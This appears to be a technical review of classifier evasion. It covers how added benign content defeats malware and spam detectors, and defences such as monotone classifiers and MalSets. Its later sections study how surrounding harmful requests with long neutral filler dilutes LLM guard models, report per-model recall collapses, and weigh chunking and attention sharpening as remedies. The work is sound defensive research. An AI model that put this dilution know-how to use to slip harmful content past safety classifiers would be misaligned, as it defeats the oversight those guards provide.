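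*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes several earlier attacks of this type. Šrndić and Laskov inserted content into malicious PDF files, and the typical score from the detector PDFrate fell from nearly 100% to about 33% (*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*). Liang, Su and colleagues got phishing pages past Google Chrome's phishing filter by adding features the filter associated with benign pages (*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*). Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from benign Android apps into malicious ones and produced an evasive version of every malware sample they tested.

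Google has since added a phishing detector to Chrome that classifies images. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* also bypassed it completely, with pages that still looked convincing to people.

### Choosing features that attackers can't reduce

The simplest way to make a classifier monotone is to forbid negative weights. Incer and colleagues instead used many decision trees, constrained so that raising a feature never lowers the score. Either method protects only against attackers who can't lower the features, so most of the work was choosing the features.

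The researchers went through the 13 categories of features in an existing malware detector and asked which changes an attacker could easily make. They dropped features that an attacker could easily both add and remove, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They kept features that are much easier to add than to remove, such as imported library functions, file operations and changes to the Windows registry. This left eight categories and about half of the original 200,000 features.

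They had to reverse some features. A signature from a trusted company is evidence that a program is harmless, so they recorded its absence as a suspicious feature. An attacker can easily add this feature by stripping a signature, but can't remove it without obtaining a trusted company's signature.

Incer and colleagues tested the monotone classifier on 1.1 million programs from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. They counted a program as malware if at least four of the products flagged it. For each of five dates, they trained on scans from before the date and tested on the next 40,000. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the monotone classifier detected 61.9% of the malware on average, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary classifier with all the original features.

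The researchers call this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It combines the effects of using fewer features and of the monotone constraint, and the study doesn't show how much each contributes.

A defender can recover most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging a program if either one does. Each then needs a stricter threshold to keep the combined false positive rate low. One combination detected 73% of the malware with a false positive rate of 1.1%. The monotone classifier caught 56% of the malware, and attackers can't get those programs past it with any of the easy changes that the researchers considered. Only the ordinary classifier caught the other 17%, so attackers could still disguise those programs.

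Microsoft quickly adopted the idea, adding monotone classifiers to its Defender antivirus in late 2018. It runs them alongside ordinary classifiers. The monotone classifiers detect less malware overall than the ordinary ones, but one of them blocks malware that the other classifiers would have missed, on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

Microsoft's monotone classifiers ignore signatures because some malware authors have obtained valid ones, often by posing as legitimate businesses. LockerGoga, ransomware that appeared in early 2019, carried a valid signature. Incer and colleagues would probably have avoided this problem, since they accepted only well-known signers who had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones. But an attacker who stole a trusted company's signing key could still lower the score, so the guarantee depends on the defender being right about what attackers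 can't do.

Defenders can also let some benign evidence lower the score if it is expensive to fake. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) suggest that the spam score of a Twitter account could fall as its number of followers rises, because spammers have to pay for followers. Their training method repeatedly searches for a pair of inputs that breaks such a rule, then retrains the classifier until no such pair exists. One of their spam account detectors satisfied five robustness rules at once. Its recall was 5.4% lower than an ordinary classifier's, and its false positive rate was 0.1% higher.

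*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts with a neural network that has no negative weights and then relaxes the restriction to regain accuracy. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotone classifiers to the log that a program produces as it runs. Each new line can raise the estimated probability of malware but not lower it, so a program can't offset suspicious behavior by acting harmlessly afterward.

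A monotone classifier's guarantee covers any amount of added content. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a PDF classifier with a more limited guarantee, which covers, for example, anything an attacker inserts under one of the 42 main branches of a document. Its false positive rate was 0.56%, compared with under 0.1% for the best classifiers without a guarantee. Two earlier attempts to protect malware detectors by adversarial training had much higher false positive rates, up to 67% and 85%.

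### What the mathematics guarantees

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the guarantee in a general form. Let P be a program and P′ any program that an attacker can make from it with the changes available to them. A function φ turns a program into a list of numerical features, and a classifier f turns those features into a score. With a threshold of τ, the classifier is robust if:

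f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

In other words, none of the available changes can get a flagged program through.

The attacker's changes cannot lower the score if the features and the classifier are both monotone. The features are monotone if none of the attacker's changes can lower any of them, and the classifier is monotone if raising a feature never lowers the score. Every feature of the changed version P′ is then at least as high as the same feature of the original P, so P′ scores at least as high as P and remains above the threshold if P was above it.

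Conversely, Gimenez and colleagues prove that one can rewrite every robust classifier as a monotone classifier on transformed features. Herzog and colleagues cite this as showing that monotonicity is necessary for robustness, which overstates the result.

The proof ranks programs by the original classifier's score and chooses transformed features that follow this ranking. The simplest choice is to use the score as the only feature, in which case the new "monotone classifier" returns the old score unchanged. Any classifier can be rewritten as a monotone one this way, including a naive Bayes filter that 29 good words can defeat, so the rewriting is only interesting if attackers can't lower the new feature.

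The proof has a gap here. It assumes that an attacker's changes never lower a robust classifier's score, but the definition of robustness only requires flagged programs to stay flagged. With a threshold of 0.5, padding could lower a program's score from 0.9 to 0.6 and the classifier would still meet that definition.

Using the verdict as the new feature instead of the score, with 1 for flagged and 0 for not flagged, easily closes the gap. An attacker can't change a robust classifier's 1 into a 0, so this feature is monotone. The theorem is then correct, but it establishes little more than that a robust classifier gives robust verdicts. It does mean that designers lose nothing in principle by considering only classifiers of the monotone form, but it doesn't help them find suitable features unless they already have a robust classifier.

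### Why proportions break the guarantee

Suppose that 40 of a program's 100 text strings are web addresses, and that a detector treats a high proportion of web addresses as suspicious. If an attacker adds 300 harmless strings, the program still contains 40 web addresses, but their proportion falls from 40% to 10%. A monotone classifier that uses this proportion as a feature will give the program the same score or a lower one. This is dilution, which lowers the feature itself before the classifier combines it with other evidence.

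A histogram that records proportions has the same problem. The proportions always add up to 100%, so raising one lowers at least one other. Averages can also fall when someone adds low values. Counts are safe as long as attackers can't remove the things being counted. Incer and colleagues used yes-or-no features such as whether a program opened at least 32 files, which an attacker can't switch off by opening more.

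Gimenez and colleagues tested how much this matters with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs that includes histograms. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each classifier had correctly flagged. An ordinary neural network withstood all eight attacks on 82.0% of the programs, compared with 71.5% for a monotone network, so the monotone constraint did not help when attackers could lower the features.

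The researchers then replaced EMBER with 40 features they had chosen because attackers would find them hard to reduce. The monotone network now withstood every attack, but it became much worse at telling malware from harmless programs. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 69.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary network with the same 40 features also withstood every attack and had an AUC of 89.9%. The ordinary network offers no guarantee against other attacks, but in this test the choice of features provided all the protection.

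Choosing features by hand requires an expert, so the researchers also built ERDALT, a system that learns from examples of attacked programs. Its first layer is trained to combine features into values that the example attacks did not lower, for instance by counting two interchangeable functions together. A monotone network then classifies the program from these values. ERDALT is provably robust only if the attacker's changes have a limited set of possible effects on the features and the training examples include all of those effects.

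With EMBER features, ERDALT had an AUC of 93.0% and withstood the attacks on 96.0% of the programs. The researchers also tried a much simpler method, in which they discarded every feature that an example attack had lowered and trained an ordinary set of decision trees on the rest. These trees had an AUC of 95.2% and withstood every attack. Both methods learned from attacks of the same kind as those in the test, so the results are weak evidence of how either would handle a new kind of attack.

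### MalSets: a monotone detector for Android apps

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets to reduce the drawbacks of monotone detection. MalSets starts from the output of Drebin, a tool that examines an Android app without running it and lists its features as text strings, including the permissions the app requests and the system functions it calls. A typical app in their data has about 200 strings.

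Most detectors that use Drebin look for a fixed set of strings, often 10,000, chosen during training. They miss any new strings, and in Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year. Many detectors also begin by adding up a contribution from each string, so benign strings can cancel out malicious ones, much as good words do in a spam filter.

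MalSets uses a general-purpose text model from OpenAI to turn each string into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar strings close together. This works even for strings that didn't exist when the detector was trained. A small neural network then converts each embedding into 200 non-negative numbers, each measuring how strongly the string matches a pattern the network has learned.

For each of the 200 patterns, MalSets then takes the highest value that any of the app's strings reaches. Adding a string can raise some of these maximums but can't lower any.

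Maximum pooling isn't sufficient to stop added content from lowering the score, because some patterns may be typical of harmless apps and have negative weights. For example, a detector might have two patterns, with weights of 2 and −3, and an app might contain a single malicious string with values of 0.9 and 0.1 for those patterns. If the attacker adds a benign string with values of 0.2 and 0.3, the first maximum stays at 0.9 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so the score falls from 1.5 to 0.9.

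The last step of MalSets therefore allows no negative weights. With weights of 2 and 1, the score in the example would rise from 1.9 to 2.1. The embedding model and the small network don't need this restriction because they process each string separately, so added strings can't change the values of existing ones.

When Herzog and colleagues restricted only the final layer of DeepDrebin, an older neural detector, the strongest attack evaded it every time. Restricting every layer stopped the attack but lowered DeepDrebin's F1 score from 0.375 to 0.131.

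The larger vocabulary helps too. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious app, plus others, a monotone detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues report that this affects 32% of malware when a detector uses a fixed set of 10,000 strings, but only 3% when it uses every string.

### How MalSets performed

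The researchers used 224,965 apps from the Google Play store, dated 2021 to 2024. They counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it, and about one app in ten met this threshold. They trained each detector on the apps from 2021, then updated it every month with the correct labels for the 400 apps whose classifications were least certain. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022.

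All five attacks transplant pieces of code from benign apps into malware, up to 100 pieces per app:

- A blind attack chooses pieces at random.
- An informed random attack uses only pieces that add something the detector can recognise.
- EvadeDroid tries random pieces and keeps those that lower the score.
- AdvDroidZero uses the detector's responses to guide a more systematic search.
- The strongest attack, APG, has full knowledge of the detector and always adds the piece that lowers the score most.

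Against detectors without a monotone constraint, even the blind attack succeeded 62% of the time on average, and APG succeeded 96% of the time. Random benign material was therefore much more effective here than in Hashmi and colleagues' email test, where it had no effect on recall.

None of the attacks evaded MalSets. This was guaranteed, because the attacks only add features, and adding features mathematically cannot lower the score. The F1 scores are more informative, since they measure how well the detectors still find malware.

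| Detector | F1, no attack | Evaded by APG | F1 under APG, no training on attacked apps | F1 under APG, some attacked apps in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD (best earlier detector) | 0.436 | 100% | 0.000 | 0.323 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.375 | 100% | 0.000 | 0.174 |
| MalSets design with negative weights allowed | 0.481 | 96.5% | 0.023 | 0.367 |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0% | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Monotone decision trees | 0.239 | 0% | 0.239 | 0.239 |

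All the scores are low, probably because malware was rare in the data and the newest apps appeared three years after most of the training data. Without an attack, MalSets did better than ten of the twelve earlier detectors in the comparison, and much better than monotone decision trees similar to those of Incer and colleagues. But the guarantee lowered its F1 score considerably. The score was 0.384, and would have been 0.481 if the last step had allowed negative weights.

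Whether the guarantee is worth the loss in performance depends on how soon attacked apps reach the training data. If they never do, the version with negative weights is almost useless against APG. If analysts label some of them every month, its F1 score under attack is 0.367, only slightly below that of MalSets, and it does much better than MalSets when nobody is attacking. A more careful attacker can lower that score to 0.303 by altering each app until the detector is confident that it is harmless, which makes analysts less likely to examine it. A defender could also run both versions together, as Microsoft does with its classifiers, and keep the guarantee for whatever MalSets flags.

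### Attackers who remove or hide features

The guarantee applies only if every string that Drebin found in the original app is still there after the attack. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation, in which an attacker deletes suspicious features or disguises them so that Drebin no longer lists them, but they acknowledge that both are feasible. An attacker can also rephrase code by replacing a suspicious function with a less suspicious one that does the same job. The original string then disappears, and the score can fall.

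Removing features is harder than adding benign content because the attacker has to keep the malware working, but software can automate much of this. The method in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* makes random changes to a malicious PDF, including deletions, and checks that the malware still works. For each of the 500 malicious files in the study, it found versions that evaded PDFrate and versions that evaded a second detector, Hidost.

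## Short harmful passages in long benign texts

An attacker who uses dilution needs only enough neutral material and doesn't have to know which words a classifier associates with harmless text. Guard models are an obvious target because developers have trained and tested most of them on short texts, but people now give chatbots whole reports, code files and long conversations.

### How much filler changes the verdict

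Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens and a classifier gives each of them a score of 4. Neutral tokens score 0, and the classifier flags any text with an overall score of 1 or more. If the classifier uses the mean and an attacker adds n neutral tokens, the score is:

score = (50 × 4) ÷ (50 + n) = 200 ÷ (50 + n)

With 150 neutral tokens the score is exactly 1 and the classifier still flags the text, but with 151 the text passes. A classifier that uses the sum gives the text a score of 200 however many neutral tokens the attacker adds, and one that uses the maximum gives it a score of 4, so neither classification changes.

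More generally, if each harmful token scores h and the threshold is t, a classifier that uses the mean misses a harmful passage when the passage makes up less than t ÷ h of the text, which is 25% in this example. A passage ten times as long needs ten times as many neutral tokens. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. At a threshold of 0.5, the attacker would still need only 351 neutral tokens, up from 151.

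The example assumes that the filler is exactly neutral. If each added token scored −0.1, the sum would also fall below 1 after 1,991 tokens, but only because the filler's negative scores would outweigh the harmful passage's positive ones.

### Why attention only delays dilution

Guard models, like other language models, combine information from different tokens through attention rather than simply averaging the tokens' scores. Each of a model's many attention heads scores how relevant every token is to the position it is processing. A function called softmax then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Each token's weight is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores.

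If the harmful tokens score no higher than the filler, attention works like an average. *LaPA²* (2025), a paper on controlling long generated texts, points out that the passage's expected share of the attention then equals its share of the text's length.

Attention does better if it scores harmful tokens higher than neutral ones. If each harmful token scores 3 points higher, it gets about 20 times the weight of a neutral token. Fifty harmful tokens then receive 87% of the attention among 150 neutral tokens, 50% among 1,000, and 3% among 30,000.

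Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that softmax attention to any single token must eventually shrink towards zero as the text grows. The proof requires a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores, which any ordinary language model has because its vocabulary is finite. If the gap is at most δ, no token can have more than e^δ times the weight of another, so adding enough tokens makes each one's share of the attention as small as you like.

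The text may have to be very long before this happens, though. When Google's Gemma 7B model processed about 4,000 tokens of code, the gap averaged 5.8 across its attention heads. A head with that gap could give a single token at most about 1% of its attention in a text of 32,000 tokens. But the largest gap was 32.7, which allows one token to have over 100 trillion times the weight of another, so the proof sets no useful limit on that head at any practical length. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much worse a guard model performs at realistic lengths.

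### Harmful texts inside Wikipedia articles

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, August 2026) tested 13 guard models on short texts surrounded by Wikipedia articles. The short texts came from 17 existing safety benchmarks and were either requests to a chatbot or a chatbot's answers, each labeled safe or unsafe.

The researchers made the filler from 500,000 English Wikipedia articles, which they divided into pieces of up to 2,048 characters. They ran several guard models on every piece and discarded any that at least one model flagged. They then built texts of eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words, and placed the short text at the beginning, at the end, or at one of three points in between. This produced 30,400 texts, of which 17,600 contained something unsafe.

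Long texts can cause problems even without dilution, for example if they exceed the length a model can handle. As a control, the researchers repeated each unsafe text until it filled the target length, which kept the unsafe share at 100%.

In the Wikipedia texts, average recall fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at 32,768. In the control, which repeated the request, it fell from 85% to 68%. The gap between the two grew from 9 to 42 percentage points, which suggests that dilution, rather than length alone, caused most of the drop in the Wikipedia texts. The control is imperfect because a request repeated hundreds of times is a very strange input, and the repetition itself may have raised or lowered recall.

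The average false positive rate fell by about 1 percentage point between the shortest and longest texts, so the models did not become less accurate on everything. The rate rose for only four models, which often produced outputs that the researchers couldn't read as a verdict and therefore counted as errors.

The average hides very large differences between models. The table gives recall in percent for ten of them.

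| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| GuardReasoner | 88.4 | 63.3 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict setting) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83.0 | 70.1 | 32.4 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4 | 17.1 | 25.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
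| WildGuard | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost the least, 15 percentage points. It reasons before giving a verdict, but so do GuardReasoner and a small Nemotron model, which lost 44 and 63 points, so reasoning alone can't explain its smaller loss.

WildGuard did worst, falling from 86% to almost 0%. About 40% of its outputs were unreadable at the longest length, but it was already missing most unsafe texts at 4,096 words. ShieldGemma labelled every text of 16,384 words or more as safe, including the unsafe ones.

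Recall also depended on where the unsafe text was. For requests of 16,384 words, average recall was 31 percentage points higher when the unsafe text was at the beginning or end than when it was in between. For a chatbot's answers, recall was highest when the unsafe text was at the beginning. A classifier that simply averaged over the text would do equally well at every position, so the unsafe share of the text can't fully explain the results.

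### From attention to the verdict

To find out why recall falls, Chen and colleagues examined six of the models at the last position of the input, just before the verdict. They propose that dilution works in three steps:

1. Attention moves from the unsafe text to the filler. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the unsafe text's share of the attention fell by a factor of 3 to 5.
2. The margin shrinks. Each model gives a score to the answer "unsafe" and another to the answer "safe", and the margin is the difference between them.
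3. When the margin falls below zero, the verdict changes to "safe".

The longest inputs were 128 times as long as the shortest, so attention to the unsafe text fell much less than that text's share of the length. The models made up for most, but not all, of the dilution. In the control, attention to the unsafe text rose with length and the margin stayed about the same or increased in most models.

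Part of the evidence for this explanation is correlational. Across 48 combinations of model and length, and after adjusting for length, attention correlated with the margin at 0.65 and with recall at 0.56. The margin correlated with recall at 0.83, as expected, because the sign of the margin decides the verdict. The researchers say that these correlations are consistent with their explanation but don't prove it. With only six models, the correlations could also reflect differences between models. For example, a better-trained guard model might both attend more to unsafe text and recognise it better.

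The researchers also hid parts of inputs that were 8,192 words or longer. When they hid all the filler from the models, recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead hid the unsafe text and left an equal amount of filler visible, recall fell to 24.0%. Shortening the input therefore helped only if the unsafe text remained. Oddly, the models still flagged 24% of the inputs with the unsafe text hidden. Either something else in the input revealed the harm, or some of the original detections were false alarms that happened to count as correct.

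Hiding the filler shows that it causes misses, but leaves open whether it does so through attention, so the researchers tested this with a second intervention. They chose the 5% of attention heads that most consistently favoured unsafe text over filler, and multiplied those heads' attention to the unsafe text by 2, 4 or 8. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points, respectively. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

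Attention therefore plays a causal role, but the largest gain from this intervention was less than a third of the gain from hiding the filler. The rest of the loss may involve other heads, or attention at earlier positions, which the intervention left unchanged.

The intervention is not a defence, because it requires knowing where the unsafe text is. The researchers also tried a version that doesn't, which makes the same heads concentrate more on whatever they already favour. The average F1 score of the six models rose from 0.65 to 0.76, while their false positive rate rose from 17% to 22%. (Splitting the input into chunks and checking each one raised the F1 score further.)

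Stronger evidence about attention comes from a different task. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find the one document that answers a question. It chose correctly 95.8% of the time with 500 documents in its input, but only 0.2% of the time with 10,000. In the layer where the model selected its answer, the correct document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, although the total output shrank by only about a third.

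*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes two general ways to counter this: sharpening attention as the input grows, and restricting it to part of the input. Gollapudi and colleagues tried both. Restricting attention in the later layers to the 256 most promising documents raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 18.8%, and sharpening raised it almost as much. A conventional search model of the same size reached 20.2%.

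Changes to attention therefore closed nearly all of the gap to the conventional model. Most of the drop from 95.8% remained, probably because choosing among 10,000 documents, many deliberately similar, is hard for any method. This part of the task is easier for a guard model, because ordinary filler contains few passages that resemble a harmful request.

### Finding every harmful sentence

General-purpose language models also miss harmful content in long inputs. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They gave small versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral numbered lists of sentences, mostly from social media, and asked which sentences were hateful, offensive or toxic. The lists ranged from 600 to 6,000 tokens, though some for Qwen2.5 and Mistral were as long as 30,000. Each setting used 128 random lists.

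To test dilution, the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. Recall fell, and so did precision, the share of flagged sentences that are harmful. The drop in recall is better evidence that dilution weakens detection, because precision tends to fall whenever harmful sentences become rarer, even if the model recognises them just as well.

They also kept the length fixed and raised the harmful share from 5% to 50%. Recall rose at every length, so length alone can't explain the misses. This supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion without relying on repeated text.

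When the models judged one sentence at a time, they found 70% to 98% of the harmful sentences, depending on the model and the type of harm, but also flagged many harmless ones. In the long lists, they flagged roughly the right number of sentences but often chose the wrong ones. Explicit abuse was easier to find than implied abuse.

This task is harder than a guard model's in that these models had to find every harmful sentence, whereas a guard model can classify a long text correctly after detecting just one. This difference may explain why the two studies found different effects of position. Ghorbanpour and Fraser generally found that harmful sentences were easiest to detect at the beginning of a list and hardest at the end, while the guard models did well at both ends of a request.

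### Whether the filler is neutral

The Wikipedia filler in LongGuard may not be neutral. The researchers kept only pieces that none of their filtering models flagged, so the filler probably looks unusually harmless to a guard model. Some of the fall in recall could therefore come from the filler outweighing the harmful passage. The control can't test this because it contains no filler.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tests smaller amounts of added text. Many chatbots search for documents related to a user's question and add them to the input. The researchers took 6,795 harmful requests, added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each, and compared the verdicts of five guard models with and without the passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and two were general OpenAI models instructed to act as guards.

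The added passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. The miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points on average. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable: 24% of its verdicts changed. When the models judged a chatbot's answers instead, 8.4% of the verdicts changed.

A single passage caused most of the changes, and using up to ten caused relatively few more. She and colleagues conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause. But each passage had at least 1,000 characters, so the first one could already reduce a one-sentence request to about a tenth of the text, and dilution could have had much of its effect by then.

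The researchers also tested 1,569 harmless requests that a guard model might mistake for harmful ones. Adding the passages changed about 14% of the verdicts, and about two thirds of these changes corrected a false positive. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, that guard models associate encyclopedic text with safety, which would be a case of outweighing. But dilution would have the same effect, because neutral text reduces the share of suspicious words in a harmless request.

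A better test compares different fillers of the same length. Chen and colleagues did this by putting 800 of their short texts into real chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia articles. The table gives the average recall of six guard models, in percent.

| Filler | 256 words | 2,048 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7 | 44.0 | 27.3 |
| Code | 83.7 | 66.0 | 49.0 |
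| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7 | 51.0 | 38.7 |

Recall fell by at least 33 percentage points with every filler, so the problem isn't specific to English encyclopedia articles. Each length had only about 50 unsafe texts, but these falls are far too large to be due to chance.

The kind of filler also mattered. At 256 words, recall was 15 points higher in code than in conversations, even though the unsafe texts were the same. If only the unsafe text's share of the length counted, recall should have been similar in both. The model may treat conversations as evidence of harmlessness, or conversations may draw more of its attention than code does when it checks for a harmful request. The results are consistent with both explanations.

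The filler's relevance to the harmful text has a smaller and less consistent effect. In LongGuard, recall was 2 to 4 percentage points higher with articles on a related topic than with random ones. She et al. found that related passages changed more verdicts than random ones for most but not all of their models.

### Whether inserted passages are realistic

All these studies assemble their inputs from separate pieces. A real conversation rarely moves from medieval churches to a request for malware and back. Ghorbanpour and Fraser acknowledge that their random lists are less coherent than natural text. They think this may have made the task easier, since the models didn't have to follow harmful content through a connected narrative. An abrupt change of topic might also make a harmful passage stand out.

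This objection is weaker when the concern is a deliberate attack, because an attacker can paste a harmful request into an encyclopedia article to evade a guard model even if the result looks unnatural. But the attacker gains nothing if the filler also keeps the chatbot from detecting the request and answering it.

LongGuard doesn't test this for its Wikipedia texts, but it does include 960 inputs based on a published attack that hides harmful requests in long, harmless texts written by a language model. The six guard models caught 65% of these on average, and their rates ranged from 35% for NemotronGuard V2 to 93% for Qwen3Guard-Gen. LongGuard has no short versions of these inputs for comparison, so it isn't clear how many misses were due to length.

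The objection matters more for ordinary moderation, where harmful sentences are usually connected to the text around them. Researchers can use real documents instead. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had experts label 491 web pages, and a classifier based on GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic ones. But nobody can make a real page ten times longer while keeping everything else the same, so real documents are much less useful for measuring dilution.

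A compromise is to work the harmful content into a coherent document. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) did this in about half of its 282 texts, which had between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens and included incident reports and conversations. A harmful statement might appear in the description of an incident, for example, or in a comment underneath.

AprielGuard, a guard model from the company ServiceNow, found 96% of the unsafe content with a false positive rate of 1%. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it found only 78%. ServiceNow also developed the test, and the paper gives no results for other guard models on it, so its texts may be easier than LongGuard's.

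AprielGuard's recall may also be high because its training data included inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Veličković and colleagues trained a much simpler model to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention stayed on the right item at those sizes but spread out as the sets grew larger. Training on long texts may therefore protect a guard model up to roughly the length of the longest inputs it was trained on, which would help most if the chatbot also rejects longer inputs.

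## Scoring each part of an input separately

The common remedy for dilution is to cut an input into parts, score each part separately, and flag the whole input if any part reaches the threshold. Filler can then dilute a harmful passage only within its own part. In the earlier example, a classifier that used the mean missed a harmful passage of 50 tokens once the whole text exceeded 200. If the classifier scores parts of 100 tokens, the part with the passage scores 2, twice the threshold, however long the rest of the text is. Even if a cut divides the passage in half, each of the two parts scores 1 and still reaches the threshold.

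This is maximum pooling, which MalSets uses for the strings in an Android app, applied to passages of text. It should also stop outweighing.

### Splitting emails to resist good words

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, treated an email as a bag of parts and counted it as spam if at least one part was spam. Their filter estimates the probability that each part is spam and combines the probabilities like this:

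P(email is spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Multiplying the parts' probabilities of being legitimate gives the chance that every part is legitimate, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that the input is spam. If the half of an email with the advertisement has a 90% probability of being spam and the half with the good words has 5%, the whole email gets 90.5%. A filter that averaged the two would give it 47.5%.

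A lot depends on how the filter splits the email, and the researchers compared four methods. Split-half cuts the email in the middle. Split-term ignores word order and sorts the words into three parts: those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail, and neutral ones. The other two methods compare the email with the average spam message and the average legitimate message, and derive one part from each comparison.

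The test used 36,674 emails from a public collection, divided by date into 11 batches. The researchers trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next, after adding up to 500 good words to half of the spam. They set the thresholds so that 90% of the flagged emails were spam.

Adding 500 good words to half of the spam messages reduced the recall of ordinary logistic regression from 0.986 to 0.567, so the filter must have missed most of the attacked messages. Recall fell from 0.972 to 0.673 with split-half, but only from 0.963 to 0.927 with split-term. The other two methods did little or no better than ordinary logistic regression.

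Split-half worked well until the attack added more than about 50 words. A longer block of good words extends past the middle of the email, so both halves can contain enough of them to outweigh the spam. Scattering the good words through the message was more effective than adding them at the end, and reduced recall to 0.506.

Split-term avoids this problem because it puts the good words in a separate part, wherever they appear. When the researchers discarded that part and the neutral one, the attack had no effect, but recall never rose above 0.757. The filter became immune by ignoring useful evidence, as the monotone malware detectors did.

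In the worst case, the attacker knows the training mail and adds every good word that the filter recognises to every spam message. Split-term then caught 74% of the spam, against 6% for ordinary logistic regression, but almost a quarter of the emails it flagged were legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all their filters defeated in this test. Against weaker attackers, split-term has the advantage of needing no attacked messages in its training data. Retraining on attacked spam also worked in their experiments, but only because the attacker kept using the same words.

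### How false positives add up

Each additional part gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a harmless part with probability p, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless inputs with n parts that it flags is:

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of benign parts and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one part of a benign 100-part input is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. With 1,000 parts, the chance is 63%. To keep the chance at 1% for 100 parts, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.01% of benign parts. That requires a higher threshold, which makes it miss more harmful parts.

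Errors on parts of the same input are rarely independent. A classifier that mistakes one page of a security manual for an attack will probably make the same mistake on other pages. The average number of false flags is still 0.1 per input of 100 parts, but they are concentrated in fewer inputs. If each affected input had ten of them, the classifier would flag only 1% of harmless inputs. If it always classified all the parts of an input the same way, the rate would be 0.1%, the same as for a single part.

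Independence is close to the worst case, since the rate for 100 parts can never exceed 100 × 0.1%, or 10%. But correlated errors are less fair, because they fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who write security manuals.

Chen and colleagues measured how false positives grow when guard models check long texts in chunks. The average false positive rate for six guard models was 14% with a single chunk and 75% with 512 chunks of 64 words. If the errors had been independent, doubling the number of chunks from 256 to 512 would have cut the share of harmless texts that pass from 36% to about 13% (0.36 squared), but it fell only to 25%. This suggests that the errors were correlated, although differences between the six models could produce the same pattern.

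Larger chunks reduce the problem. With chunks of 512 words, the longest texts had only 64 chunks and the false positive rate was 35%. But a larger chunk leaves more room for filler around a harmful passage. Chunks of 256 words gave the best balance between recall and precision for the longest texts, while the shortest texts were best left whole.

### Chunking and sharper attention in guard models

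No chunk size was best in every case, so Chen and colleagues chose one for each guard model and text length, separately for requests and answers. They could also choose not to chunk. The guard model first classifies the whole text, then checks the chunks only if it did not flag the whole text.

Their other remedy, sharpening, divides the scores in selected attention heads by a number below 1, called the temperature, before softmax turns them into weights. This widens the gaps between the scores. In the earlier example, 50 harmful tokens among 30,000 neutral ones received only 3% of the attention. At a temperature of 0.5, their lead over the neutral tokens grows from 3 points to 6, and they receive 40%.

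The researchers tuned both remedies on part of their Wikipedia texts, then tested them on the rest and on four other sets of long inputs. The table gives averages for six guard models.

| Test | Measure | No remedy | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts in Wikipedia articles | F1 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Requests preceded by many harmful examples | Recall | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
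| Requests inside long harmless texts | Recall | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
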